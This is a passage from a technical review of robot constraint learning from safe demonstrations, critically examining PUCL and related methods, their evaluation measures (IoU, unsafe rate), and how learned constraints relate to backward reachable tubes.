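The first method's final advantage over MECL nearly disappeared in Ant-Wall, a task Peng and Billard took from Anwar and colleagues. They attribute this to the task's simple, flat boundary. The method still ended with no violations. The expert supplied 45 demonstrations of 500 steps each, about 21 times as many states as in Point-Obstacle. Peng and Billard describe the ant's state as 27-dimensional, although Liu and colleagues list 113 dimensions for the standard version.

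The absence of violations is weak evidence that the method located the wall. The ant earns reward for the distance it covers in any direction, so it can run to the right and earn as much as it would on the left without coming near x = −3. For the same reason, a run into the forbidden region need not earn more than a demonstration, so comparing returns may reveal little. The result does show that training with the first method does not break down on a more complex robot.

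### Reaching with a simulated arm

PUCL's reaching tasks use a simulated Panda, a seven-joint robot arm. The state is only the position of the arm's tip, in two or three dimensions, and the action is the tip's velocity, so the tasks are closer to moving a point around an obstacle than to controlling seven joints. The learned constraint covers only the tip, so it wouldn't keep the elbow from hitting something.

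The tip starts from a random position and must reach a goal by the shortest path. Peng and Billard compared PUCL with MECL, the naive classifier and GPUCL, the variant that selects infeasible examples by density. All four methods used constrained reinforcement learning and the same network sizes, with ten runs each.

PUCL did better than the other three methods on both measures in both tasks. Its unsafe rate was close to zero by the end of training, while its IoU stayed below 0.8 in two dimensions and below 0.6 in three. The learned regions were therefore noticeably wrong in places, but the errors seldom led the policy into the true obstacle.

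MECL's accuracy fell late in training on the two-dimensional task, partly because of constraint forgetting. Its learned constraint also covered some states that the expert had visited. PUCL's selection step is meant to prevent that error, so this is direct evidence for the design, though it comes from a plot of one learned constraint.

The August 2024 version of the PUCL paper covers these two tasks and the cups. In the journal version's abstract, Peng and Billard mention four environments and state that PUCL outperformed the other methods in both accuracy and safety.

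### Constrained reinforcement learning or modulation

In the three-dimensional task, Peng and Billard also compared PUCL's two ways of obtaining a policy, running each 15 times. The table gives the averages and their spread at the end of training.

| Measure | Constrained reinforcement learning | Dynamical-system modulation |
|---|---|---|
| IoU | 0.46 ± 0.09 | 0.42 ± 0.01 |
| Recall | 94.2% ± 4.5% | 99.9% ± 0.1% |
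| Precision | 47.6% ± 10.0% | 42.1% ± 1.3% |
| Unsafe rate | 0.47% ± 0.82% | 0.15% ± 0.56% |
| Training time | 13.4 ± 1.7 minutes | 4.7 ± 0.4 minutes |

Both versions found nearly all of the true forbidden region, but their precision was below 50%, so more than half of what they marked as forbidden was free space. Modulation was faster and gave much more consistent constraints from run to run.

Peng and Billard describe modulation's unsafe rate as much lower and attribute this to its safety guarantee. The guarantee may have helped, but it covers only the learned region. Modulation also had higher recall, so there was less forbidden space that it had failed to mark and that its policy could enter. The comparison doesn't separate these two explanations.

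Nearly all of modulation's violations must have come from a single run. Its unsafe rate had a mean of 0.15% and a standard deviation of 0.56 percentage points, which is about as large as the deviation can be with 15 runs, because a rate can't be negative. For example, 14 runs with no violations and one with a rate of 2.25% would produce these figures. Most modulated policies were therefore safe or almost safe, but one was worse than the average suggests. The violations under constrained reinforcement learning were less concentrated. With so few runs, the difference of 0.32 percentage points between the averages could be due to chance.

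An unsafe rate per step also doesn't show how many trips include a violation. If each trip takes 100 steps, a rate of 0.47% might mean that nearly half the trips clip the obstacle for one step, or that about one trip in 20 spends ten steps inside it. If the obstacle is a glass, one step could knock it over, so the first case would knock over about ten times as many glasses.

Peng and Billard recommend constrained reinforcement learning for tasks with more complicated motion or rewards.

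### New starts and goals among the cups

The cup task tests whether a learned constraint remains useful when the rest of the task changes. Four tall cylinders, arranged in a convex shape, represent the cups. Peng and Billard trained PUCL with modulation on 19 demonstrations. They then moved the goal, chose new starting points and pointed the nominal velocity at the new goal. They kept the constraint function unchanged, and the modulation used it to bend the new paths around the cups.

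The arm avoided the cups in the paths that Peng and Billard plot, which supports the claim that the constraint is reusable.

However, the paper presents the result as an illustration and reports no IoU or unsafe rate. A learned region twice as large as the cups would produce a similar picture if the arm could still get around it. The test also leaves the cups in the same place, so it doesn't show that the network has learned a general rule about cups, such as how far to stay from a cup that has been moved.

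*ILCL* (2025), which learns constraints on how events unfold over time, uses a more demanding test of transfer, with 10, 4 and 4 randomly generated new environments for its three tasks. It trains a new policy in each environment under the learned constraints, then generates 1,000 trajectories with varied starts or goals. A similar test of PUCL could show how often a transferred constraint fails, and whether it fails more often when the robot approaches from a side the expert never used.

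PUCL's two reaching tasks are simulated, and the paper's text describes no trial on a physical arm. A real arm would follow its commands with some error and delay, which could push it across a boundary that the simulated arm only touches.

### The dispute over measures

Anwar and colleagues evaluated learned constraints by training policies on them and measuring how much reward the policies earned and how often they violated the true constraint. Peng and Billard object that these results also depend on the algorithm that trains the policy, so two methods could learn identical constraints and still get different scores.

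Their main evidence is the rerun described earlier of MECL's experiment on the half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged robot with 18 state dimensions. Anwar and colleagues had concluded from reward and violations that MECL learned better constraints than the naive classifier. In the rerun, the naive classifier matched MECL on IoU, and it also matched MECL on reward after Peng and Billard lowered its cutoff. Judging by reward alone had led to a problem with policy training being mistaken for a problem with the constraint.

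Peng and Billard note that the naive classifier with the lower cutoff is very close to their own first method. Lowering the cutoff fixed the policy's training on this task, but the rerun gives no sign that PU learning finds a more accurate constraint than MECL.

Peng and Billard acknowledge that direct comparisons with the true constraint, such as IoU, count every infeasible state equally, although states near the boundary are usually more important. An error deep inside an obstacle will rarely affect a robot that has learned to stay out of it.

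A constraint that is slightly too loose can also get about the same IoU as one that is slightly too tight, although the loose one is more dangerous. Suppose a robot moves in a plane, can reach 1.5 m/s and must not exceed 1 m/s. In velocity space, the forbidden region is the ring between circles of radius 1 and 1.5 m/s. The robot is rewarded for speed, so it goes as fast as the fitted constraint allows, which is more than 1 m/s if the constraint is too loose.

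| Fitted limit | IoU | Robot's speed | Unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 m/s | 0.87 | 0.9 m/s | 0% |
| 1.1 m/s | 0.83 | 1.1 m/s | 100% |

The two fitted limits are almost equally accurate by IoU, but the robot is safe under one and breaks the rule at every step under the other. Unlike an obstacle, which affects only the part of a path that passes it, a speed limit can affect the whole trip.

The IoU score also depends on where the test points lie. Suppose the true wall is at x = −3 and the fitted wall is at x = −2. If the points run from x = −10 to x = 10, the true forbidden region is 7 units wide and the predicted one is 8, so the IoU is 0.88. If they run only from −5 to 5, the widths are 2 and 3, and the IoU falls to 0.67. This matters for any constraint without an outer edge, including those in Point-Circle and Ant-Wall.

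IoU figures from different papers can also follow different rules for what counts as infeasible. PUCL uses a fixed cutoff of 0.5, while Zhang and colleagues, in their maze experiments, mark the 15% of grid points with the highest predicted cost as unsafe. If only 10% of a maze were unsafe, even a perfect ranking of the points would get an IoU of only 0.67 under this rule. Their figures are therefore not directly comparable with PUCL's.

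The same maze experiments support Peng and Billard's criticism of policy-based measures. Zhang and colleagues gave a path planner the true constraint and had a simple controller follow the planned path. In three of the four mazes, the robot still spent 1.8% to 6.0% of its time steps in forbidden space because the controller cut the path's corners. Judging the constraint only by these violations would have wrongly suggested that it was inaccurate.

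A robot with a low unsafe rate can still fail at its task. In one of the mazes, IQ-Learn, a method that imitates the expert without learning an explicit constraint, violated the rule in only 0.1% of steps but reached the goal from just 5 of 20 starts. A robot that never left a safe starting point would have no violations at all. Peng and Billard's two main measures, IoU and the unsafe rate, don't record whether the robot reaches its goal. Zhang and colleagues also report the number of goals reached and the return, which reveal this kind of failure.

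### Tuning and independent tests

Peng and Billard used different settings for almost every task. In the first method, the constraint network ranged from a single layer of four units in Point-Circle to two layers of 16 in Point-Obstacle. Four units can represent little more than a few nearly straight edges, which suits the region between two parallel walls in Point-Circle. A user who didn't know the boundary was so simple might choose a larger network and get a different result.

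MECL used different settings from the first method. Its penalty weight was twice as high in Point-Obstacle and Ant-Wall, and its constraint network's learning rate was a sixth as high in the two point-robot tasks. Separate settings can make a comparison fairer, because two algorithms rarely work best with the same ones, but only if Peng and Billard put similar effort into tuning both. The list of final settings doesn't show how many alternatives they tried.

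PUCL also needed adjustment. Between the two reaching tasks, the distance threshold changed by a factor of four and the penalty rule's proportional gain rose from 1 to 20. If Peng and Billard chose these values by comparing IoU or unsafe rates, they relied on the true constraint, which a real user wouldn't have. The published scores would then show what PUCL can achieve with good settings rather than what a user should expect on a first attempt.

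The choice of tasks also somewhat favors the new methods. Their clearest advantages over MECL come from tasks that Peng and Billard designed. On Ant-Wall, which was taken from earlier work, the first method barely beat MECL. Peng and Billard did have good reason to design their own tasks. Each of the ten simulated locomotion and balance tests in the survey by Liu and colleagues limits a single quantity, such as horizontal position, speed or thigh angle, so none could show that a method learns a curved region.

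Independent tests would help show how much of the advantage depends on those choices. Peng and Billard's university lists the first paper as a preprint from July 2024, while the PUCL paper passed peer review at a journal. No other group is known to have replicated either method, and no later benchmark is known to include PUCL.

Some related work leaves PUCL out for understandable reasons. *ILCL* compares its method with two other constraint learners, but it studies rules over time, which PUCL cannot represent. Zhang and colleagues compare their method with others that learn from fixed data sets, whereas PUCL has to run new policies in a simulator. The survey's table of key algorithms doesn't include either PU method. Peng and Billard's own experiments are therefore the only published measurements of PUCL's performance that have been found, though these omissions are not evidence that it performs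 badly.

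## When the fitted constraint is too tight or too loose

A fitted constraint is too tight where it forbids feasible states and too loose where it permits infeasible ones. IoU penalizes both errors, but a constraint that is too tight makes the robot take needless detours or keeps it from reaching its goal, while one that is too loose may let the robot break the true rule.

Suppose the arm gets a new start and goal, again 95 cm apart with the cup halfway between them, and takes the shortest path that the fitted constraint allows. The true forbidden circle has a radius of 15 cm. The table compares three fitted circles.

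| Fitted radius | Area relative to the true circle | Robot's path | Part of the path inside the true circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.6 cm | half | 97.4 cm | 26.0 cm |
| 15 cm | equal | 99.8 cm | none |
| 21.2 cm | double | 104.6 cm | none |

Both wrong circles have an IoU of 0.5. The large one makes the robot's path about 5 cm longer, while the small one lets more than a quarter of the path run through the forbidden region. The large circle causes more trouble if the user wants the arm to pick up something 18 cm from the cup's center, because the robot can't reach it even though the true constraint allows it.

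A constraint that is far too tight can also cause violations. Suppose every demonstration passes in front of a cup, and the network marks everything beyond a straight line touching the cup's near edge as forbidden. The user then sets a goal directly behind the cup. Every route to the goal ends in forbidden space, and constrained reinforcement learning gives each forbidden step the same penalty, whether or not it hits the cup. The route with the fewest forbidden steps goes straight through the cup. With modulation, the robot would stop at the line instead.

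### How large the learned regions were

A low unsafe rate doesn't show whether a constraint is too tight. If the fitted unsafe region covers the whole true unsafe region, a policy that obeys the constraint has an unsafe rate of zero, even if the fitted region is ten times too large.

A constraint that is too tight also doesn't hurt performance on the demonstrated tasks. If the network accepts every demonstrated state, the robot can still follow the expert's path, so a well-trained robot can get at least the expert's return from the same start. The benchmark by Liu and colleagues reports both the violation rate and the reward that a robot collects before its first violation. That reward can reveal a constraint that is too tight, but only if the test includes trips that the experts didn't demonstrate.

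Precision and recall together give the size of the fitted region. Let T be the volume of the true infeasible region, P the volume of the predicted one and O their overlap. Recall is O/T and precision is O/P, so

recall / precision = P / T.

Peng and Billard don't report the ratio of the learned region's size to the true region's size, but it follows from the averages they give for the three-dimensional reaching task. The ratio was about 2.0 (94.2/47.6) with constrained reinforcement learning and about 2.4 (99.9/42.1) with modulation. The unsafe rate was below 1% with both methods.

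The reinforcement learning version learned a constraint that was much too tight in some places and slightly too loose in others. For every 100 liters of truly forbidden space, it forbade about 198 liters, of which 94 were truly forbidden and 104 were free. It missed the other 6 liters of truly forbidden space. These figures are approximate because a ratio of averages can differ from the average ratio. Precision also varied between runs. With recall unchanged, the learned forbidden region would be 1.6 times the size of the true one if precision were one standard deviation above its mean, and 2.5 times if it were one standard deviation below.

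The ratio doesn't show where the extra volume is. If the extra volume formed an even margin around the sides of a cylinder with a radius of 5 cm, doubling the volume would add 2.1 cm to the radius. That would be a reasonable safety margin around one glass, but it would close any gap narrower than 4.2 cm between two glasses. The extra volume can hardly consist of states from which a collision is already unavoidable, because the tip of this simulated arm can stop or turn instantly.

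The journal version of the PUCL paper adds a task with a speed limit. PUCL's IoU was nearly twice as high there as in the three-dimensional obstacle task, but its policy was unsafe about seven times as often. The arm could move at up to 0.58 m/s along each axis, but the hidden constraint limited it to 0.48 m/s along x and 0.19 m/s along z. PUCL learned from 30 demonstrations and reached an average IoU of 0.87 over eight runs, with an unsafe rate of 3.5%, compared with 0.77 and 28.1% for MECL.

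The speed limit makes a high IoU easy to get, because it forbids about 73% of the velocities the arm could otherwise use. If the test points cover the full range evenly, a function that forbids every velocity has an IoU of 0.73, only slightly below MECL's. The journal version adds the half-cheetah, where PUCL had the highest IoU of the four methods but the second-best unsafe rate.

### What makes a constraint too tight

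The most direct cause of an overly tight constraint is a small distance threshold, d_r. Peng and Billard point out that if d_r were zero, nearly every undemonstrated state the policy visits would count as infeasible. A high cutoff has a similar effect in their first method, because raising a trained network's cutoff can only enlarge the forbidden region.

Having few demonstrations also tightens PUCL's constraint. Adding a demonstration never increases a policy state's distance to its nearest demonstrated states, and may reduce it. With more demonstrations but the same policy states and d_r, the distance rule therefore selects the same infeasible examples or fewer.

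Poor coverage causes similar errors in methods without a neural network. In one experiment with a simulated car, Chou and colleagues found a cluster of wrongly forbidden cells to one side of the obstacle. Some trajectories that outperformed the expert had crossed the obstacle and then passed through a region that no demonstration covered, so the integer program could account for them by forbidding cells in either place.

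An expert's habits can have the same effect, as with the expert who always stays 25 cm from the cup. Whether this is an error depends on what the user wants. Peng and Billard introduce their speed limit as a personal preference for slower motion and count it as part of the true constraint. If the reward in that task was still minus path length, moving faster along the same path would not have increased it, so returns gave no evidence of a limit. A learner that infers a limit anyway would also infer one from an expert who moves slowly out of caution but doesn't mind if the robot moves faster.

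PUCL's loop can correct a constraint that is too loose more easily than one that is too tight. If the fitted constraint permits a shortcut that the true constraint forbids, the next policy may take it and supply new infeasible examples. When the fitted constraint forbids free space, the policy learns to avoid that space, and the memory buffer keeps the wrong labels until training ends.

### What makes a constraint too loose

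A large d_r leaves out infeasible states that lie close to the demonstrations. This problem is worst when the expert follows the edge of the forbidden region, and PUCL's expansion step only partly fixes it.

The fitted constraint can also be too loose when the true constraint never reduces the expert's return, because no trajectory with a higher return exists to reveal it. How often this happens depends on the reward. Chou and colleagues note that when the objective is to minimize path length, a straight stretch of a demonstration provides no unsafe examples, because no shorter path exists between its ends.

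The fitted constraint can be too tight or too loose in regions that neither the expert nor the policy visits, because the network's scores there are extrapolations. PUCL's constraint network uses leaky ReLU units, so it is piecewise linear before the final step that squeezes its output between 0 and 1. Far enough along any straight line, its score therefore either stays constant or approaches 0 or 1. The network can give a score of 0.99 to a point near many demonstrations or to one with no data within a meter.

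### The threshold experiment

Peng and Billard varied the threshold d_r in the three-dimensional reaching task and measured the IoU and the unsafe rate, averaged over five random seeds. They report the results only as curves and conclude that performance can depend relatively strongly on the threshold. In the half-cheetah task, they also replaced straight-line distance with two other measures. The results were similar once they had chosen a suitable threshold for each, so the choice of threshold seems to matter more than the choice among these measures.

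The published threshold for the reaching task, 0.03, produced the region that was about twice as large as it should have been. A higher threshold would probably have raised precision and lowered recall. The best threshold therefore depends on how much more harmful a violation is than a detour, and the threshold with the highest IoU may not have the lowest unsafe rate.

A user can't repeat this experiment on a real task, because both measures require the true constraint. Peng and Billard acknowledge that choosing d_r is tricky. They argue that a setting like this is generally unavoidable because infinitely many constraints are valid solutions. In future work, they hope to learn a distance measure that adapts to the task.

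### Why safe demonstrations cannot settle the question

Chou and colleagues' 5 × 5 grid shows how many constraints can fit the same data. The table gives the number of possible unsafe sets left after each demonstration.

| Demonstrations | Sets that fit the demonstrations | Sets that also explain the better trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262,144 | 11,648 |
| 2 | 4,096 | 48 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 12 |
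| 4 | 256 | 3 |

Since 256 is 2⁸, the four demonstrations left eight of the 25 cells in doubt and covered the other 17. The better trajectories showed that six of these eight are unsafe. At least one of the remaining two must also be unsafe, which leaves three possibilities.

Better trajectories cannot show that a cell is safe. Each one implies only that at least one of its cells is unsafe, so marking more undemonstrated cells as unsafe is always consistent with the data. The largest possible unsafe set, which contains every undemonstrated cell, therefore fits every data set of this kind. Only more demonstrations, or direct information about which states are safe, can show that a constraint is too tight.

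Chou and colleagues can identify cells that are certainly unsafe by marking one cell at a time as safe and checking whether the integer program still has a solution. If it doesn't, the cell is unsafe in every set that fits the data. The resulting constraint isn't too tight if the grid and time steps are fine enough, but it is often too loose. In their experiments, the certainly unsafe set tended to be much smaller than the true unsafe set.

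They also prove that if the robot moves at most Δx per step, no data can show that a state is unsafe when it lies more than Δx inside the edge of the forbidden region. A trajectory that goes deeper must pass through other unsafe states, and any of those could account for the violation. With 5 cm steps, at most the outer 5 cm of the circle around the cup, or 56% of its area, can be proved unsafe.

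This uncertainty is harmless because a robot that can move only 5 cm per step can't jump over a forbidden ring 5 cm wide, so the label of the states inside the ring doesn't affect where it can go. IoU still includes those states, so a function that forbids exactly the ring scores only 0.56. Uncertainty about free space behind an obstacle is more serious because the label there determines whether the robot can use that space.

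Agreement between training runs doesn't resolve the uncertainty either. With modulation, PUCL's IoU in the three-dimensional task varied by only 0.01 between runs, but the learned region was about 2.4 times too large, so the runs agreed while making the same error.

### Choosing between small and cautious constraints

Many constraints fit the data, so a method needs a way to choose among them. One common choice is the smallest constraint that explains the expert's behavior. The survey by Liu and colleagues gives the example of an expert who takes a detour and three forbidden regions that fit the path. One region blocks the direct route and explains the detour. The other two have little influence on the expert's behavior, so a preference for small constraints leaves them out. MECL's regularizer encodes the same preference.

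A small constraint can explain the demonstrations well and still be dangerous on a new task. The expert's path around the cup is 99.8 cm long. The shortest path around a very thin, 30 cm wall centered on the cup would be 99.6 cm, so the wall explains the demonstration if we allow for even small mistakes by the expert. But the wall has almost no area, and a robot moving parallel to it, 5 cm to one side, would pass through the forbidden circle.

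The opposite choice is to forbid whatever the expert didn't do. In the benchmark paper, Liu and colleagues say it is reasonable to infer that places no expert visited are unsafe, though they also describe the goal of constraint learning as finding the smallest set of constraints. Kim and colleagues discuss a 2023 method by Lindner and colleagues that treats all unseen behavior as unsafe and limits the robot to mixtures of demonstrated behavior. The method can be used without knowing the reward, but the robot may perform very poorly on a new task.

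Whether a constraint should err on the tight or the loose side depends on how bad each error is in the task. Suppose knocking over a glass is 99 times as bad as an unnecessary detour around a free state. A state should then be forbidden once the probability that it is infeasible exceeds 1%, which corresponds to a cutoff of 0.99 on the feasibility score. PUCL's cutoff of 0.5 would be right if the two errors were equally bad. However, this calculation requires scores that are accurate probabilities, and PUCL's scores are least reliable where there are no data. Raising the cutoff may not help there, since the network can give an infeasible state a score close to 1.

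### Demonstrations of several tasks

Kim and colleagues make the learned constraint less tight by combining demonstrations of different tasks that share one constraint. For example, a kitchen robot should not break plates, whether it is serving food or washing up. They explain that a single task often produces a constraint that is too tight because many reinforcement learning methods keep some randomness in the policy, which gives the robot some chance of visiting every reachable state. A learner that compares these visits with a single expert's path is then rewarded for forbidding everything off that path.

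They tested this in a simulated maze with an ant-like robot. The robot could pass through the walls, but the true constraint forbade it, and the learner had to infer where the walls were. The ten tasks required the robot to travel from starting positions on the left to different cells in the rightmost column. A network trained on one task learned false walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. A network trained on all ten approximately recovered the maze.

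Training ten separate networks and then combining them did not work. Each network was trained on only one task, so its predictions about the corridors that other experts used were guesses. Forbidding a cell whenever any network forbids it keeps every false wall, and averaging mixes guesses with evidence. Joint training uses one expert's path as evidence against a false wall that another task suggested.

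Kim and colleagues also prove that a learner can identify the constraint exactly from enough tasks, but it needs as many distinct expert policies as there are state-action pairs. Every expert must be optimal and must give up some reward to obey the constraint. A grid of 25 cells with four actions would need 100 such experts. Kim and colleagues consider exact identification too strong a goal, because a robot needs a correct constraint only where its tasks might take it.

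A weaker result covers new tasks drawn at random from the same source as the training tasks. To estimate each candidate constraint's average excess violation to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, the number of training tasks has to be of the order of

log(|F|/δ) (2T)² / ε²,

where |F| is the number of candidates, T is the number of steps per trajectory and δ is the allowed chance of failure. With 1,000 candidates, 100 steps, an error of one violation per trajectory and a δ of 5%, this comes to about 400,000 tasks if the unstated constant is 1. Ten tasks were enough in the maze, so the formula is far too pessimistic to tell a user how many demonstrations to collect.

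The maze experiment is good evidence that varied tasks reduce tightness, but Kim and colleagues compare the learned walls by eye and don't use a PU classifier. PUCL should benefit too, since demonstrations with new goals cover more free space and leave fewer states beyond d_r. The user would have to know the reward for each task, which is easy if the tasks differ only in their goal. New goals can also reduce looseness by revealing an obstacle that didn't affect the original demonstrations.

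### Choosing where demonstrations start and end

Demonstrations of randomly chosen tasks may repeat information the learner already has. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Qiu, Chiu and Chou, 2025) instead chooses start and goal states that should produce informative demonstrations. It represents the constraint with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions that also gives the uncertainty at each point.

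In each round, the method samples several plausible constraint functions from this distribution and finds the most uncertain point on each one's boundary. It then looks for a start and a goal on opposite sides of that point, so that the shortest permitted path between them should touch the boundary there. If the obstacle bulges outward at that point, the method takes a line just inside the obstacle's edge and extends it until both ends, which become the start and goal, are outside. If the edge bends inward, the method searches for them at a right angle to the boundary. The correct shape is unknown, so the method tries both and collects an expert demonstration for each.

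Qiu and colleagues compared this with randomly chosen starts and goals. The table shows how many test points each approach misclassified.

| Task | Test points | Errors with chosen starts and goals | Errors with random starts and goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot, first constraint | 2,500 | 1 | 53 |
| Wheeled robot, second constraint | 2,500 | 0 | 22 |
| Wheeled robot, third constraint | 2,500 | 11 | 127 |
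| Quadcopter | 27,000 | about 219 | about 1,558 |

With the wheeled robot, both approaches classified most of each obstacle's interior correctly, and the improvement was mainly near the boundaries. Qiu and colleagues also report better results on a real seven-joint arm, but they give no accuracy figure because the arm's seven-dimensional space is hard to sample.

These results don't carry over directly to PUCL. The method behind them relies on the KKT conditions, so it needs locally optimal demonstrations and equations for the robot's motion. PUCL's network doesn't provide a measure of uncertainty, and the close agreement between its modulation runs suggests that training several networks wouldn't reliably provide one. The earlier method also assumes that the expert can start from any state it selects. Its settings require only a 55% probability that a proposed start or goal is safe, or 30%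 in some cases, so a person might have to reject some proposals.

### Checking a fitted constraint

A user who can't collect many more demonstrations can also apply the earlier hold-out check on d_r to the finished network. If the network classifies any state on a held-out demonstration as unsafe, it is too tight there, provided that the expert obeyed the rule. Holding out each demonstration in turn and retraining would be practical in the three-dimensional task, where ten runs of constrained reinforcement learning would take a little over two hours.

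A constraint that permits all the held-out demonstrations may still be too tight. If it permits ten out of ten, it could still block up to 26% of similar trips, at 95% confidence. PUCL's two-dimensional task had only four demonstrations in total, too few for even a test of that size. The check also can't detect a constraint that is too loose, because a network that permits everything passes it.

The user could supply the missing evidence by labeling violations in simulation, where no real cup is at risk. They would look at simulated positions of the arm and mark those that are too close to a cup. If the network classifies even one marked position as safe, the constraint is too loose. There seems to be no published test of this check with a PU classifier, but the number of positions the user might need to check can be estimated with simple arithmetic.

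A constraint as tight as the one learned in the three-dimensional task would be easy to detect this way. With modulation, about 58% of the learned forbidden region was free space. If the user judged five random positions from that region, there would be about a 99% chance that at least one was free.

Looseness is much harder to detect. If the user judged 20 random positions from the permitted region and found no violation, up to 14% of that region could still be infeasible, at 95% confidence. In a large workspace, this could exceed the total volume of the obstacles. Lowering the limit to 1% would take about 300 positions. Checking only permitted positions near the learned boundary would take fewer, but it would miss any obstacle that the network had failed to detect at all.

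## What the learned region stands for

A robot with momentum can become unable to avoid failure before it fails, because it may be moving too fast to stop in time. The states in which it has already failed form the failure set, which equals C\* when the constraint depends only on the state. The states from which it can no longer avoid failing form the backward reachable tube, which contains the failure set. Some motion planning papers, such as *Safe Low-Altitude Navigation in Steep Terrain with Fixed-Wing Aerial Vehicles* (2024), call a state an "inevitable collision state" if every possible path from it leads to a collision.

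Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, argue that constraint learning from safe demonstrations recovers this tube rather than the failure set. The tube depends on what the robot can do, which affects whether a second robot can use the same constraint.

### A car in front of a wall

Suppose a car drives straight toward a wall. *Traffic models with adversarial vehicle behaviour* (2017) derives the braking distance by setting the car's kinetic energy equal to the work its brakes do. For a speed v and a deceleration b, the distance is v²/(2b).

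At 10 m/s, a car that brakes at 5 m/s² needs 10 m to stop, so a safe expert driving it toward a wall is never 6 m away at that speed. A car in that state hasn't touched anything yet, but even with full braking it would hit the wall at 6.3 m/s. A car that brakes at 10 m/s² needs only 5 m, so the same state is safe for it.

| State | In the failure set? | In the tube with brakes of 5 m/s²? | In the tube with brakes of 10 m/s²? |
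|---|---|---|---|
| 6 m away at 5 m/s | no | no (stops in 2.5 m) | no (stops in 1.25 m) |
| 6 m away at 10 m/s | no | yes (needs 10 m) | no (stops in 5 m) |
| 6 m away at 12 m/s | no | yes (needs 14.4 m) | yes (needs 7.2 m) |

Both cars have the same failure set, the wall itself. Each car's tube also includes every state in which the distance to the wall is less than v²/(2b), so the car with weaker brakes has the larger tube.

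### The theorem

Qadri and colleagues first prove that avoiding the failure set and avoiding the tube lead to the same best policies. An expert who avoids the failure set must also avoid the tube, because failure is inevitable from any state inside it. The tube contains the failure set, so avoiding the tube means avoiding both. An expert following either constraint therefore satisfies the other, and we can't tell from optimal demonstrations, however many we have, which one the expert was following.

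Their main theorem identifies the region that an ideal learner marks as unsafe. The proof has four steps:

1. The learner starts with no constraint and trains a policy to maximize reward plus entropy, a bonus for random behavior. This policy visits every state with some probability, including those in the tube.
2. The expert maximizes the same objective but obeys the true constraint. It visits every state outside the tube and none inside.
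3. The learner trains a classifier to tell the two sets of states apart. If P and D are the shares of time that the policy and the expert spend at a state, the best possible output there is log(P/D).
4. Inside the tube D is zero, so the output is infinite. Everywhere else it is finite. The states with an infinite output are therefore exactly the tube.

The theorem requires exact optimization, unlimited data and a classifier that can represent any function of the state. Qadri and colleagues call the assumptions other than exact optimization fairly mild, but it is hard for an expert's demonstrations to cover every safe state. They acknowledge this and point out that demonstrations of many tasks together cover more of the safe states than demonstrations of a single task.

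Random actions alone may not give full coverage. A car 10 cm from the wall and driving away from it at 10 m/s is in a safe state, but a car that accelerates at 5 m/s² needs 10 m to reach that speed from rest. Unless the car starts in this state, it can only get there by coming through the wall. In a simulator, a policy with no constraint might drive through the wall, but the expert never would. The classifier would then mark this safe state as part of the tube. The theorem therefore also requires starting points from which the expert can reach every safe state.

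### Whether the theorem covers a PU classifier

The first result also applies to PU learning, because it concerns the expert, not the learner. As long as recordings don't stop just before a crash, safe demonstrations contain no states from the tube, so neither of Peng and Billard's methods gets positive examples from it.

The theorem covers the naive classifier, whose ideal score, D/(D + P), is zero exactly where log(P/D) is infinite. The classifier would recover the tube under the theorem's conditions if its cutoff were zero. Peng and Billard's first method uses cutoffs such as 0.2, so it also forbids safe states that the policy visits at least four times as often as the expert.

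The tube also conflicts with that method's random-labeling assumption. For the car with weaker brakes, C\* permits the state 6 m from the wall at 10 m/s, so the state is feasible in the sense used so far. But no safe expert can demonstrate it, so it has no chance of being labeled. The assumption can hold only if "feasible" means outside the tube.

The theorem does not cover PUCL, because PUCL trains on only some of the policy's states, most of them farther than d_r from the demonstrations. Suppose the demonstrations covered every safe state of the car with weaker brakes, and a difference of 1 m counted the same as one of 1 m/s. The doomed state at 6 m and 10 m/s would then be about 1.9 from the nearest safe state, so PUCL would select it as infeasible if d_r were 1 but not if d_r were 2. PUCL's learned region may therefore include only part of the tube, along with safe states that no demonstration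 came near. There seems to be no published comparison of PUCL's region with a computed tube.

For a robot with momentum, Peng and Billard's goal of recovering C\* therefore asks for more than safe demonstrations contain.

### An experiment with two simulated cars

Qadri and colleagues tested their theory with the multi-task algorithm of Kim and colleagues. The state was a car's position and heading, and the obstacle was a circle of radius 1. The more agile of two cars could change its forward speed by up to 1.5 in either direction and turn at up to 1.5 radians per second. For the other car, both limits were 0.7. The learner had about 200 demonstrations with different starts and goals.

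For comparison, the paper computed each car's true tube by Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. This method solves a game in which the controller acts to avoid the obstacle and a disturbance, such as wind, acts to push the car into it. The calculation used a grid with 200 points in each of the three dimensions, or 8 million in total.

The learned regions looked similar to the computed tubes, and the less agile car had the larger region. Qadri and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to limited coverage by the experts. They also plot accuracy, precision and recall over three seeds, but according to the caption, these metrics compare the learned region with the failure set. If the caption is right, only the visual comparison supports the claim that the region matches the tube.

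Unlike the car in front of the wall, both of these cars can immediately cancel their normal forward speed of 0.6 and stop. The tube is larger than the obstacle only because the disturbance can push the car at up to 0.6 along each axis. When facing the obstacle, the agile car can reverse at 0.9, while the other can reverse at only 0.1. The experiment is therefore evidence that the learned region depends on the robot's controls, but it doesn't test the effect of momentum.

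The disturbance also means that a collision is not always inevitable from a state in this tube. A state is in the tube if the worst possible disturbance would cause a collision, so an expert could pass through it unharmed in milder wind. The proof that experts avoid the tube, however, assumes that the collision is certain.

### Leaving speed out of the inputs

A classifier that uses only position can't represent the tube for the car in front of the wall. Suppose some demonstrations pass the point 6 m from the wall at 5 m/s. The network learns that this position is feasible, so it must give the same score to a car that passes it at 10 m/s.

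Whether this causes a crash depends on how the robot uses the constraint. A planner that plans the whole trajectory with a model of the car's braking will start braking at least 10 m away, because any later start leads into the forbidden wall. A controller that checks only the next state would detect no violation at 6 m, when it is already too late to stop.

Leaving speed out can also make the constraint too tight. If every expert turns back 12 m from the wall, a position-only network may classify everything closer as unsafe, even for a car moving at walking pace. But if the demonstrations include slow approaches right up to the wall, the network can learn roughly where the wall is, which doesn't depend on the car's brakes.

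For this reason, Qadri and colleagues suggest learning constraints on features that don't depend on the robot's dynamics. PUCL's feature map ψ allows this, but the user has to know which features are suitable.

### Test tasks that hide the difference

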